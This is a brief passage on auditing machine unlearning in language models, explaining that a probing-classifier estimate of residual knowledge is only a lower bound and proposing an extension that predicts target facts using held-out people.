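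A high estimate of residual knowledge suggests that the information remains, but a low one doesn't show that it is gone, because the estimate is a lower bound. The audit has so far covered only facts learned through fine-tuning, and it requires access to both models' internals. An evaluator could connect it with a knowledge graph by training the classifiers to predict the object of a target fact, such as a birthplace, instead of membership in the forget set. The test would need people who weren't in the classifiers' training data, because otherwise the classifiers could memorize each person's answer.
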